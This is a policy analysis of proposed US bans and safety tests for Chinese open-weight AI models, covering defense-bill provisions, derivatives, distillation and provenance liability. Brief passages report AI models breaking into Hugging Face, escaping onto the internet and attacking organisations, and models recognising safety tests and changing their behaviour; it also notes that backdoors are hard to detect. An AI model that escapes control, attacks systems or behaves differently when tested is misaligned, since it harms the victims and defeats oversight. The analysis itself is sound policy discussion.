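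But the closed labs have other competitors too. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Amazon all have their own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely with each other. A ban would weaken price competition, probably by a good deal at the cheap end of the market, but not end it. Huang doubts that the closed labs are losing out at all. He thinks open models introduce people to AI, and many then pay for a closed service because it is more convenient and performs better.

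The July letter does not answer the House committees' warning that subsidised Chinese prices will rise later, but open weights partly protect against this. If Moonshot triples the price of its API, an American host can keep serving the Kimi weights it already has at whatever price it chooses, though this protection does not extend to Moonshot's next model.

### What startups and researchers would lose

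The startups' letter cited a survey of founders in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes the signers' warning that losing access would be a "tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors would still have the cheap models. The figure covers open models from every country, so it overstates how many startups a ban on Chinese models would affect. The overstatement may be small, since most of what American enterprises spend on open models goes to Chinese ones.

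Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it, change it and test the result, because an API shows them only the model's answers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). An American open model would serve for much of this work, but not for checking whether Kimi has a hidden trigger. A ban without a research exemption could therefore stop tests that might produce evidence for the ban.

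How much everyone else would lose depends on the American alternatives, which in late 2026 were behind but usable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. A company forced to switch from Kimi to Ergo would be using a model about 12 weeks further behind.

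For a customer service assistant, that delay hardly matters. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimated in September that open models trailed closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they could complete, but that either kind was good enough for tasks under eight hours. A twelve-week delay matters more to a company like Anysphere, whose coding product competes directly with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A model that is good enough can also cost too much to run, and the House Homeland Security Committee considered price as well as performance when it found no competitive American alternative.

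The American supply of open models is growing, however. A major American lab returned to open weights in the six weeks before Mozilla's September edition, and Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, announced a new model in July. Both opponents of a ban and its supporters in Congress want the government to speed up this growth. They differ mainly on whether to restrict Chinese models before the American ones are ready.

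### Reasons that also apply to American weights

Removable safeguards and growing hacking ability are concerns with any capable open-weight model, including Amazon's Ergo. A law that named only Chinese developers would not apply to Ergo, but people could later use the same argument to restrict American weights. Catasta told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent".

The precedent argument does not weaken the reasons specific to China, such as Beijing's power over developers and the political slant in their models. A restriction based only on those reasons, such as a ban in classified systems, would give nobody much reason to restrict Ergo.

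Schnapper-Casteras wants the government to "focus on conduct, not code". He proposes enforcing the law against credential fraud, prosecuting trade-secret theft and restricting prohibited organisations' access to advanced chips and large-scale computing. Agencies could still refuse to buy Chinese models. He also asks how a ban would treat an American startup's improved version of a Chinese model, or a derivative that someone later hosts in Europe. Besides his post at the Atlantic Council, he is general counsel of a venture firm that invests in AI.

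His approach works well for distillation, because opening thousands of fake accounts is an identifiable act. It works less well for misuse, because prosecutors can charge a hacker only after an attack, if they can find the hacker, and by then others have the same weights. He also compares the alarm over Chinese AI with earlier alarms over Linux, strong encryption and Bitcoin, none of which Washington banned. Supporters of restrictions can cite Huawei instead, but neither comparison settles how dangerous the next open model will be.

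The letter's signers admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that openness still improves security on balance, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and outside researchers can find flaws in published weights. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is a good example of the benefit to defenders. The comparison with open-source software is weaker, because nobody can read a model's weights line by line as a programmer reads source code. Mozilla also found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data.

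Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the security argument in a statement Anthropic published on July 27. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while the defence would take years. The letter's examples all come from cybersecurity, where a defender can often fix a flaw within days, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

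Amodei agrees with the critics that, for misuse, it does not matter whether a model comes "from China or anywhere else". He concludes that the government should test every sufficiently capable model, while Sacks concludes that it should leave them all alone.

The US government has already restricted American models because of what they can do. In June 2026 it issued an export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide because it could not enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service. Anthropic objected that other models had the same capability. The Next Web pointed out that the open-weights letter uses the same reasoning, that a restriction takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules. Both models were closed, so the order is no precedent for recalling released weights, but it makes it harder to dismiss the fear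 that restrictions will spread to American developers.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly asked for a ban on open models. OpenAI (2025) came closest to asking for a ban on Chinese ones, in its March 2025 submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It compared DeepSeek with Huawei and warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate the models.

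In the same document, OpenAI proposed sorting countries into tiers for exports of American AI technology. Security requirements for data centres in the top tier, which would cover American allies, "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment such as Huawei chips and on "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether OpenAI meant every Chinese model or only those with these faults. Either way, the ban would apply to particular data centres, and OpenAI did not propose to stop American companies in general from using DeepSeek. It also called the choice between open and closed AI a "false choice" and said the country needs both.

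In July 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework. The company has not described that framework in detail. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini read this as opposition to a ban, though she noted that he never quite said so. She suggested that OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

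Dean Ball, who had recently joined OpenAI's policy staff, made the remarks that harmed the company most. He wrote that he expected the government to have agencies issue informal guidance that would spread fear and doubt, creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" for anyone who used Chinese models without banning the models. Weber and Renbarger wondered whether he also wanted this, and Sacks called the idea "completely unacceptable". Ball then wrote that he was not recommending "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). His posts are better evidence of what he expected than of what OpenAI requested.

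Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese weights would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could do that with a secret model, so whether an American company like Airbnb uses Qwen does not affect that risk.

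Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, exempting weaker models from startups and universities. Anthropic has also acted on its own. In September 2025 it stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. Zhou reported that in October 2026 it introduced "preserved thinking", a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

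Anthropic has not publicly proposed a ban, but the policies it has proposed would still help it commercially. Chip controls and action on distillation would slow Moonshot down. Mandatory tests could be harder for open models to pass, because a tester would have to assume that users will remove the safeguards. Opponents of restrictions also have commercial interests. They include Nvidia, cloud hosts that sell access to Chinese weights, and startups that want lower bills.

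The accusation that the labs privately seek a ban rests on unnamed sources. One source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs "or their allies" came forward every three to five months with an idea to ban open-source models, but did not name the labs or the allies. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, Palazzolo and Efrati made a milder claim based on their own sources, that the two companies were raising alarms about Chinese open models and lobbying for government reviews to cover Meta and SpaceX too.

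The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI told the Times that open and closed models both have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment. Several outlets have reported similar things, so the labs probably did lobby for tougher treatment of Chinese models. There is much weaker evidence that they asked for a ban on open models in general, and that claim contradicts what both have said in public.

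If the labs did want a ban, they lost to larger companies. The Times reported that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised the opposition through private messages and calls. Nvidia's alliance for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. After the outcry, the administration backed away from sanctions and a trade blacklist.

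## The case for one safety test for all models, American and Chinese

Some opponents of a ban on Chinese models want more regulation of AI. They think the gravest dangers are cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. These dangers come from what a model can do, so they want the government to give Kimi, Claude and GPT the same safety test.

Reports in July 2026 of attacks by American models helped the case for a single test, since a ban on Chinese models would not have prevented the attacks. While Washington was arguing about Kimi K3, it emerged that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that governments had spent the week on whose models to use, although the break-in was the bigger news. Anthropic then reported that its own models had escaped onto the open internet and attacked three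 organisations. Both companies discovered the incidents only days or weeks after they happened.

American labs send models to CAISI before release, but no law requires them to. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing. The government has instead stepped in case by case. In June it restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. According to Sexton, officials had not determined that Fable was more dangerous than other models, and they later lifted the restrictions without explanation. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

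### The proposal in Just Security

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, describes how a common test could work. Before release, a tester would assess each highly capable model for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control. Only models that passed could enter the American market. Testing would continue after release, and the government could withdraw a model if a later test found a flaw.

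The article leaves open who would run the tests. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have CAISI oversee a network of approved auditors. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Cato Institute. Because CAISI has no legal authority to regulate, the Foundation for American Innovation suggests that CAISI supply the test methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

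The near-consensus on testing that Just Security describes roughly holds for running the tests, but there is much less agreement on what should happen when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan lets the government block or reverse one. Obernolte and Trahan followed their draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. Sexton points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

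The Just Security article proposes keeping safety separate from the dispute over copying. Under its proposal, Anthropic would take any claim that Moonshot stole its work to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. This is one of the weaker parts of the proposal because the *ClearCorrect* ruling limits the commission to physical goods, so it probably could not block a download of Kimi's weights.

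The article also argues that China could hardly object to American tests, because it screens AI models itself before they reach the Chinese public. According to Compliance Week, the Chinese rules are narrower, applying to services offered to the public in China rather than to models as such, and they don't cover research or internal tools. An American test would also be easiest to enforce on public services.

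Just Security would ideally have a neutral international agency do the testing, with every government accepting its results. It suggested using the US-China AI dialogue in September to invite China to help build one. The White House has since set up an incident hotline with China, though this falls far short of a joint testing agency. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

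### Testing as the basis for restrictions

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security on August 17, also begins with common tests, but its author expects them to lead to restrictions on Chinese developers. The author led AI diplomacy at the State Department and has written about Chinese models for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The first step is to test Chinese models quickly and publish the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the government did not publish the findings for months. The author estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI test regularly, and wants close allies to join CAISI in standing assessments.

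NIST would then write standards for every model, American or foreign, open or closed. It cannot make them binding, but others can, as when its guidance on protecting sensitive government information later became a condition of defence contracts. The author expects cloud companies and large buyers to adopt the AI standards first and federal procurement to follow.

These standards would cover different risks from those in the first article. They would test for jailbreaks, agent hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", but not for biological weapons or loss of control. The ideology test is worded neutrally, but American models would rarely fail it. The author thinks no Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards as a whole.

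In the last step, the Commerce Department would use its supply-chain power to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. The proposal cites two precedents, Commerce's ban on Kaspersky and its connected-car rule. Commerce banned Kaspersky because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, however well its software performed. If Commerce treated Moonshot the same way, Kimi could pass every test and still face a ban. The connected-car rule fits the testing plan better, since test results could determine which models and uses to restrict. But it too applied only to companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, so an American model that failed would face no equivalent ban.

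The author also wants tighter chip controls and sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models. The first article, by contrast, describes the idea that Chinese open models are too risky and American ones are not as a "smokescreen for protectionism".

The two articles disagree mainly about whether Beijing's power over a developer is itself a danger. If it is, a good test result is only limited reassurance, because the next version could be different. If the danger lies in what a particular model does, there is little reason to reject a model that passes.

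### Support in Congress and among safety groups

Anthropic supports parts of both proposals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, compares frontier models with aircraft and says the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails a safety test. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standard. But the company also wants chip controls and action on distillation, which are aimed at Chinese labs. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's legislative proposals have met a "chilly reception".

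Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, called in July for mandatory safety tests of cutting-edge models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*. Senator Hawley, who proposed the import ban on Chinese AI, also wants tests for American labs. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the bill would prohibit deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer complied with the programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

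Among advocacy groups, Third Way's proposal comes closest to the first Just Security article. Sexton would require vetting for any lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States and would bar models that fail from the market. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes government examiners and an emergency power to recall a deployed model. A recall order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The paper does not discuss foreign or open-weight models, which would be the hardest to recall.

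The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes compulsory testing. It argues that voluntary tests at CAISI are enough, and that coercive power would let officials block models to extract political concessions. In its framework, Anthropic tries to limit that danger by confining the agency to a list of specific violations, and suggests that the agency might have to go to court to impose penalties.

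### One test, three models

Suppose Congress required a test for cyber, biological and control risks before release, and let only models that passed onto the American market.

For a closed American model, such as a new version of Claude, the testers would work with the developer to switch off the outer safeguards and measure what the model can do, then switch them back on to see whether an attacker could get past them. A very capable model might still pass, because Anthropic's framework is based on the risk that remains with the safeguards running. If the model failed, the developer would withhold it, fix the safeguards and try again. If a flaw appeared after release, the developer could switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

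Passing would be harder for an American open-weight model, such as a new version of Amazon's Ergo. The testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so they would fine-tune a copy to remove them and measure what it could do. The result would depend almost entirely on the model's capability. If the model failed, Amazon could not publish the weights. It could instead sell access through its own cloud with filters in place, or retrain the model without the most dangerous material and submit it again.

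A developer might also pass the test with a closed model and publish the weights a year later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the release of weights among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment. If testers found a serious flaw after publication, Amazon could remove its own copy and the government could order American hosts to do the same, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

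Kimi K3 is a real example of the third case, a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot launched it on its own service on July 16, UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights on July 27. So the testers had time to examine the model before anyone could download it. But they tested only cyber ability, and Moonshot's hosting limited them to a selection of tests. Their overall cyber score for K3 came from a single benchmark. Testing for biology and loss of control as well would have taken longer.

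Nobody has set a pass mark, so it is hard to say whether K3 would have passed. It was much less capable of carrying out attacks than the best American models. But the public can use those models only behind filters, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a tester could reasonably pass a stronger closed model and fail K3.

If K3 had failed the test on July 23, the government could have blocked Moonshot's app and API and told American hosts not to offer the weights. But it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights on a server in China four days later. From then on, K3 would have been in much the same position as an American open model that failed after release. A common test therefore has the same enforcement problem as an origin-based ban. Unlike a ban, though, it would require the government to publish a reason, and Moonshot could get its next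 model accepted by making it safer.

The FRONTIER Act might not cover K3, however. It applies to any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce", including Chinese ones, but it covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens. By comparison, Alibaba used about 36 trillion to train Qwen3. Reinforcement learning adds operations, but K3 may well still fall below the threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

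Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably cover K3 if Moonshot also had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A law meant to treat equally dangerous models alike would need a threshold based on capability. Both Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation suggest adopting one eventually.

### Objections to a common test

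A foreign developer does not need American permission to publish a model. Lawfare points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order against Anthropic, and marketed it as a model any enterprise could download across borders. If American rules delay closed models at home, some customers may turn to untested foreign ones. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with China taking part, to work. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

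Supporters can reply that Chinese labs want American customers. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot presumably hopes to earn something from those agreements. If American hosts could offer only models that had passed the test, refusing it would cost Moonshot money.

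Chinese labs have also tended to wait between launching a model and publishing it, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Testers could use that time, but a developer that expected to fail the test could publish everything at launch.

None of this would stop a criminal from downloading a model that failed. For misuse, the main benefit of testing foreign open models may be early warning. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AISI as saying that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities become available without safeguards. Regular tests would help defenders estimate how long they have.

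Tests can also miss things, particularly when a model can tell it is being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore safety lab, found that several Chinese models recognise safety tests and change their behaviour, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of this awareness. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised tests, so the problem affects American models too.

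A planted backdoor would be even harder to catch. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* treats backdoors as measurable, which is optimistic because no known test can rule one out. A common test would set a minimum for the whole market, so agencies could still be stricter about their own suppliers and keep Chinese models out of classified systems.

Defenders of open models object that a common test would restrict the release of American weights, as they fear. Supporters of the test cannot really deny this, because they want the rules to cover American labs. They propose instead to limit the burden to the most capable models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach in which a developer's freedom to publish weights depends on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds universal testing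 defensible in principle, but points out that Anthropic is a well-funded company. A small open-weight developer could find the same test much harder to afford.

The test would limit the release of the strongest open models, and it could restrict American developers most. The government could stop Amazon from publishing a model that failed, but it could only keep a failed Moonshot model off the American market. Unless China enforced a similar test, a rule that treated both companies alike could leave Chinese labs as the main source of the most capable downloadable models.

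## How far the bans bind American companies

Under current law, an American company that turns a Kimi model into a product can still sell it to most buyers, including civilian federal agencies. Two bills before Congress would stop it from selling to some of them. Supporters of restrictions usually describe them as measures against Chinese developers. Opponents expect them to hurt American companies that use, host or build on Chinese weights, which is only partly true of current law.

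### Section 1651 of the Senate defense bill

Section 1651 of S. 4784, the Senate's version of the NDAA for fiscal 2027, would amend section 1532, the existing Pentagon ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer. According to the text on Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, the amendment would add ten developers: Baidu, Zhipu AI (Z.ai), Moonshot AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The Secretary of Defense would not have to find that any of them posed a risk. The ban would cover "any artificial intelligence" they develop, including a ByteDance image filter as well as a chatbot.

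The list looks hastily drafted. One entry is "Mistral-rival Minimax", which seems to be left over from a news article (Mistral is a French AI company). The list also omits StepFun, one of the six companies that federal agencies accused of distillation in September.

The Secretary could still ban StepFun's models through guidance. Section 1532 now requires the Secretary only to "consider issuing" guidance against other Chinese developers, and section 1651 would require the Secretary to issue it. But the Secretary would still decide which of them pose a national security risk, so the guidance could cover only a few.

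Contractors would get 90 days to stop using a model after the Secretary issued guidance against it, but apparently no such period for models from the ten named developers. Section 1532 gave contractors 30 days from its enactment in December 2025, and section 1651 does not restart that period. Read literally, the ban on Kimi and Qwen would bind contractors on the day the bill became law.

The rest of section 1532 would stay as it is. Contractors could still use the banned models in work unconnected with a defense contract, and the Secretary could still grant waivers. Section 1651 adds no exemption for commercial software and sets no minimum level of use.

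### Derivative models and their makers

Current law does not specify whether a model that an American company fine-tunes from DeepSeek's weights still counts as a DeepSeek model. Section 1651 would settle the question by banning derivatives. It defines a derivative model as one whose "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come "in whole or in material part" from another model, and it lists fine-tuning, quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory), distillation and merging as examples.

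A model covered by the definition stays covered even after an American company retrains it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to remove the Chinese slant and answer questions Beijing censors. Under section 1651 the Pentagon would have to remove that version too. The ban would also cover the many derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen.

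The bill is less clear about models several generations removed from a banned one. It bans derivatives of the named companies' models but does not separately ban derivatives of those derivatives. If a company fine-tuned Cursor's Composer 2, the resulting weights would still come largely from Kimi, so the model would probably count as a derivative. After enough retraining and merging, a developer could argue that Kimi's part was no longer "material", which the bill does not define.

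Section 1651 would also change the legal status of some American companies. Section 1532 lets the Secretary issue guidance against AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company". The term now covers companies that have ties to China or another listed country, or that appear on certain government lists. Section 1651 would extend it to any entity that "produces or provides" a derivative of a covered company's model, wherever that entity is based.

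An American startup that sold one model built on Kimi would therefore become a covered company. If the Secretary found a national security risk, the guidance could also exclude the startup's other models, including any trained without Chinese weights. The grammar of section 1532 leaves it unclear whether the AI or the company has to pose the risk. The startup could presumably stop being a covered company by withdrawing the Kimi-based model, since the definition is in the present tense.

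The definition produces odd results for companies that host models. An American cloud company that offered Moonshot's original file would not become a covered company, because the original is not a derivative, but the company would become covered if it first quantized the file to save memory.

A large contractor could also get the label by buying a smaller company. SpaceX, a major defense contractor with its own AI models, was due to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to a report that Slashdot reposted. If SpaceX sold a Kimi-based coding model directly, it would meet the definition. A Secretary would be unlikely to treat SpaceX as a security risk for that reason, but the bill would allow it.

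### The House bill and the final text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 8800, includes a "requirement for guidance and prohibition" on AI from certain companies, according to the heading of section 1522 in the version that the House Armed Services Committee reported in June. The heading suggests that the House also wants to make the guidance compulsory, but it doesn't show whether the ban names Moonshot or includes derivatives. Section 1812 deals with Federal Acquisition Security Council exclusion orders for companies on the Chinese military list. DHS used an exclusion order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies, so this section could matter to companies that build on Alibaba's Qwen.

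*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported on October 15 that the full House had passed its bill but that only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Neither chamber appears to have published a merged final text by early December. Negotiators could still narrow or drop section 1651.

### The China FIREWALL Act

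Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, on October 1, 2026. According to Zhou, it would bar the entire federal government from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Other federal laws use that term for companies under Chinese jurisdiction, so Moonshot would presumably qualify. Agencies would have to remove any banned applications they already have, and the White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.

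The bill would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, so an American software company could lose federal customers if its product uses one. Zhou describes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

A ban on software that "relies on" Kimi would most naturally cover a chatbot built on the model, which stops working without it. It would not naturally cover a payroll program that a programmer wrote with Kimi's help, because the finished code runs without any model. The phrase "developed using" in the DHS order on DeepSeek is looser and, read literally, could include ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek as an assistant, although DHS may not have intended this.

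### A coding tool built on Kimi

Suppose a company in Ohio downloads Kimi K3 from an American repository and fine-tunes it into a coding assistant. It runs the model on American servers, sends nothing to Moonshot and sells the tool under its own brand. Its customers are a state agency, a civilian federal agency such as the Department of Agriculture, and a defense contractor that writes software for the Air Force.

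| Rule | State agency | Civilian federal agency | Defense contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Allowed in most states, doubtful in Texas | Allowed | Allowed unless the Secretary acts against Moonshot |
| Senate NDAA, section 1651 | No change | No change | Banned in defense contract work, allowed in other work |
| House NDAA, section 1522 | No change | No change | Depends on which companies and derivatives it covers |
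| China FIREWALL Act | No change | Banned | Probably allowed for writing code, but banned inside software sold to an agency |
| No Adversarial AI Act | No change | Unclear for a fine-tuned model | No change |
| Cassidy–Rosen bill | No change | No change | No change, because it covers only DeepSeek |

Whether the state agency can buy the tool depends on the state. Most state bans name DeepSeek, so they don't affect a tool built on Moonshot's Kimi. The Kansas statute also covers AI platforms controlled by a country of concern, but the Ohio company controls this one. Texas has put Moonshot on its prohibited list but hasn't said whether the ban covers downloaded weights, so a cautious official there would probably refuse to buy the tool.

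The Department of Agriculture can buy a tool built on a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi today, because the DHS order covers DeepSeek but not Moonshot. GSA's pending contract rule could change that if the final version keeps the requirement for American AI. GSA would then have to decide whether a fine-tuned Kimi is American. The No Adversarial AI Act would probably put Kimi on a government list, but the list might not cover the tool, which has a different name and developer.

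Section 1651 would bar the defense contractor's programmers from using the tool on the Air Force project, although they could keep using it for a commercial customer. The ban applies to the contractor, so the Ohio company would not break the law by selling the tool, but it would lose the sale or have to offer a second version built on an American model. Code the tool had already written for the Air Force could probably stay, because the section bans the AI but not the software it has written.

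If the Ohio company had started from DeepSeek instead of Kimi, it would already have lost the civilian agency as a customer under the DHS order. The defense contractor would also be taking a legal risk, because section 1532 bans "successor" AI without defining the term.

Senator Hawley's import ban would probably not apply to any of these sales, since the Ohio company downloaded its weights inside the United States.

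### American models trained on Chinese answers

The treatment of distillation is harder to defend, because the weights in a distilled model can be entirely American. Suppose an American lab trains a model from scratch on ten trillion tokens of its own data, then on one billion tokens of worked programming solutions written by a downloaded copy of Kimi. Kimi's solutions make up 0.01% of the training data, but they could account for much of the model's coding skill.

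The Pentagon can use this model under section 1532 because an American lab developed it. Section 1651 counts distillation as a way of making a derivative, so whether it covers the model would depend on whether the model came from Kimi "in material part". It did not if the test is the share of training data, but it may have if the test is how much worse the model would be without Kimi's answers.

The bans may also reach NVIDIA, which trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models, released in 2025, partly on answers generated by DeepSeek R1. The models learned much of their step-by-step reasoning from those answers, so R1's contribution looks material. If it is, the Pentagon would have to remove the models, and NVIDIA would be a covered company for as long as it offered them.

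A lab can also use a Chinese model without copying any of its text. The lab might use Qwen to grade answers from the lab's own model and reward the good ones, or to filter low-quality pages out of a training dataset. In both cases, Qwen's judgements would affect the American model's weights. The definition includes "any other adaptation technique", which might cover the grading but would be hard to apply to the filtering.

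The argument for including distilled models in the bans is that a model can learn more than skills from its teacher. If Kimi's answers about Taiwan follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, a model trained on them may repeat it. This is a weak reason to ban a model trained only on Kimi's solutions to programming problems. Such a model could still pick up insecure coding practices, but the Pentagon could test for those directly.

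Section 1650 of the same bill handles a similar problem more carefully. It would require the Pentagon's AI vendors to cite the sources behind their models' outputs and to flag foreign propaganda. It also orders the department to set thresholds for partial reliance on such a source, and states that its sourcing rules don't stop vendors from training on any data. Section 1651 has neither safeguard. The training-data protection applies only to section 1650's own requirements, so it would not help a vendor whose model counted as a derivative.

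The China FIREWALL Act might not cover distilled models. Once trained, a model distilled from Kimi can run without it, so it does not rely on Kimi in the ordinary sense.

### Proving where a model came from

The Pentagon would need a way to learn what AI a product contains. Section 1652 of the Senate bill would stop it from signing, renewing or extending contracts for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an AI bill of materials. This would have to list the supplier, origin, lineage and licence of every model, and the supplier, creator and country of origin of every dataset. The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours. The House bill is more cautious and calls for a report on whether it is feasible to require bills of materials in defense purchases.

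An honest supplier could document a fine-tuned model quite easily. The Ohio company would have the original Kimi files and their hashes, along with its own training logs. If it were large enough to need a separate agreement with Moonshot, it would have that on file too.

A supplier that hid its use of Kimi could be exposed if someone examined the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an investigator with both models could compare them number by number and find a close match. The layers would also have the same dimensions, and the models would probably split words into tokens in the same way. The supplier can prevent this comparison by selling access only through an API. An investigator could then send the tool unusual prompts and look for answers characteristic of Kimi, but finding them would be grounds for suspicion, not proof.

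Distillation is much easier to hide. The new model's weights started from different numbers, so comparing them directly with the original model's weights doesn't reveal it. Anthropic has records of the requests when a Chinese lab distils Claude, but an American lab that distils a copy of Kimi on its own machines has the only records. The lab might even describe the resulting dataset as American because it was produced on machines in the United States. The lab's answers to the bill's questions about the data's creator and lineage should reveal the Chinese source, but only if they are honest.

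Suppliers may also be honestly mistaken. A company that buys training data from an outside firm may not know that the firm used Qwen to write it. A bill of materials would at least give each buyer a reason to ask its supplier about this.

### Liability for a false answer

Neither section 1651 nor section 1652 sets a penalty for lying about a model's origin, so the government would rely on existing law, mainly the False Claims Act, which Freshfields cites in its warning about section 1532. Under that act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share of the recovery, which gives an engineer who knows which base model was used a strong reason to come forward. Deliberately lying to a federal agency is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases.

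A company is liable under the False Claims Act only if it knows that a claim is false, deliberately avoids finding out or recklessly disregards the truth. If the Ohio company tells the defense contractor that its tool runs on an American model, and the contractor repeats this to the Pentagon in good faith, the contractor would have a good defense. The Ohio company could still be liable for causing the false claim. The contractor's position would be much worse if its engineers had read that the tool was built on Kimi and nobody had asked the Ohio company about it.

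The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Concealing the use of a Kimi model would probably meet that test if Congress had banned the model by name. The government's case would be weaker if officials had learned about the model and kept paying.

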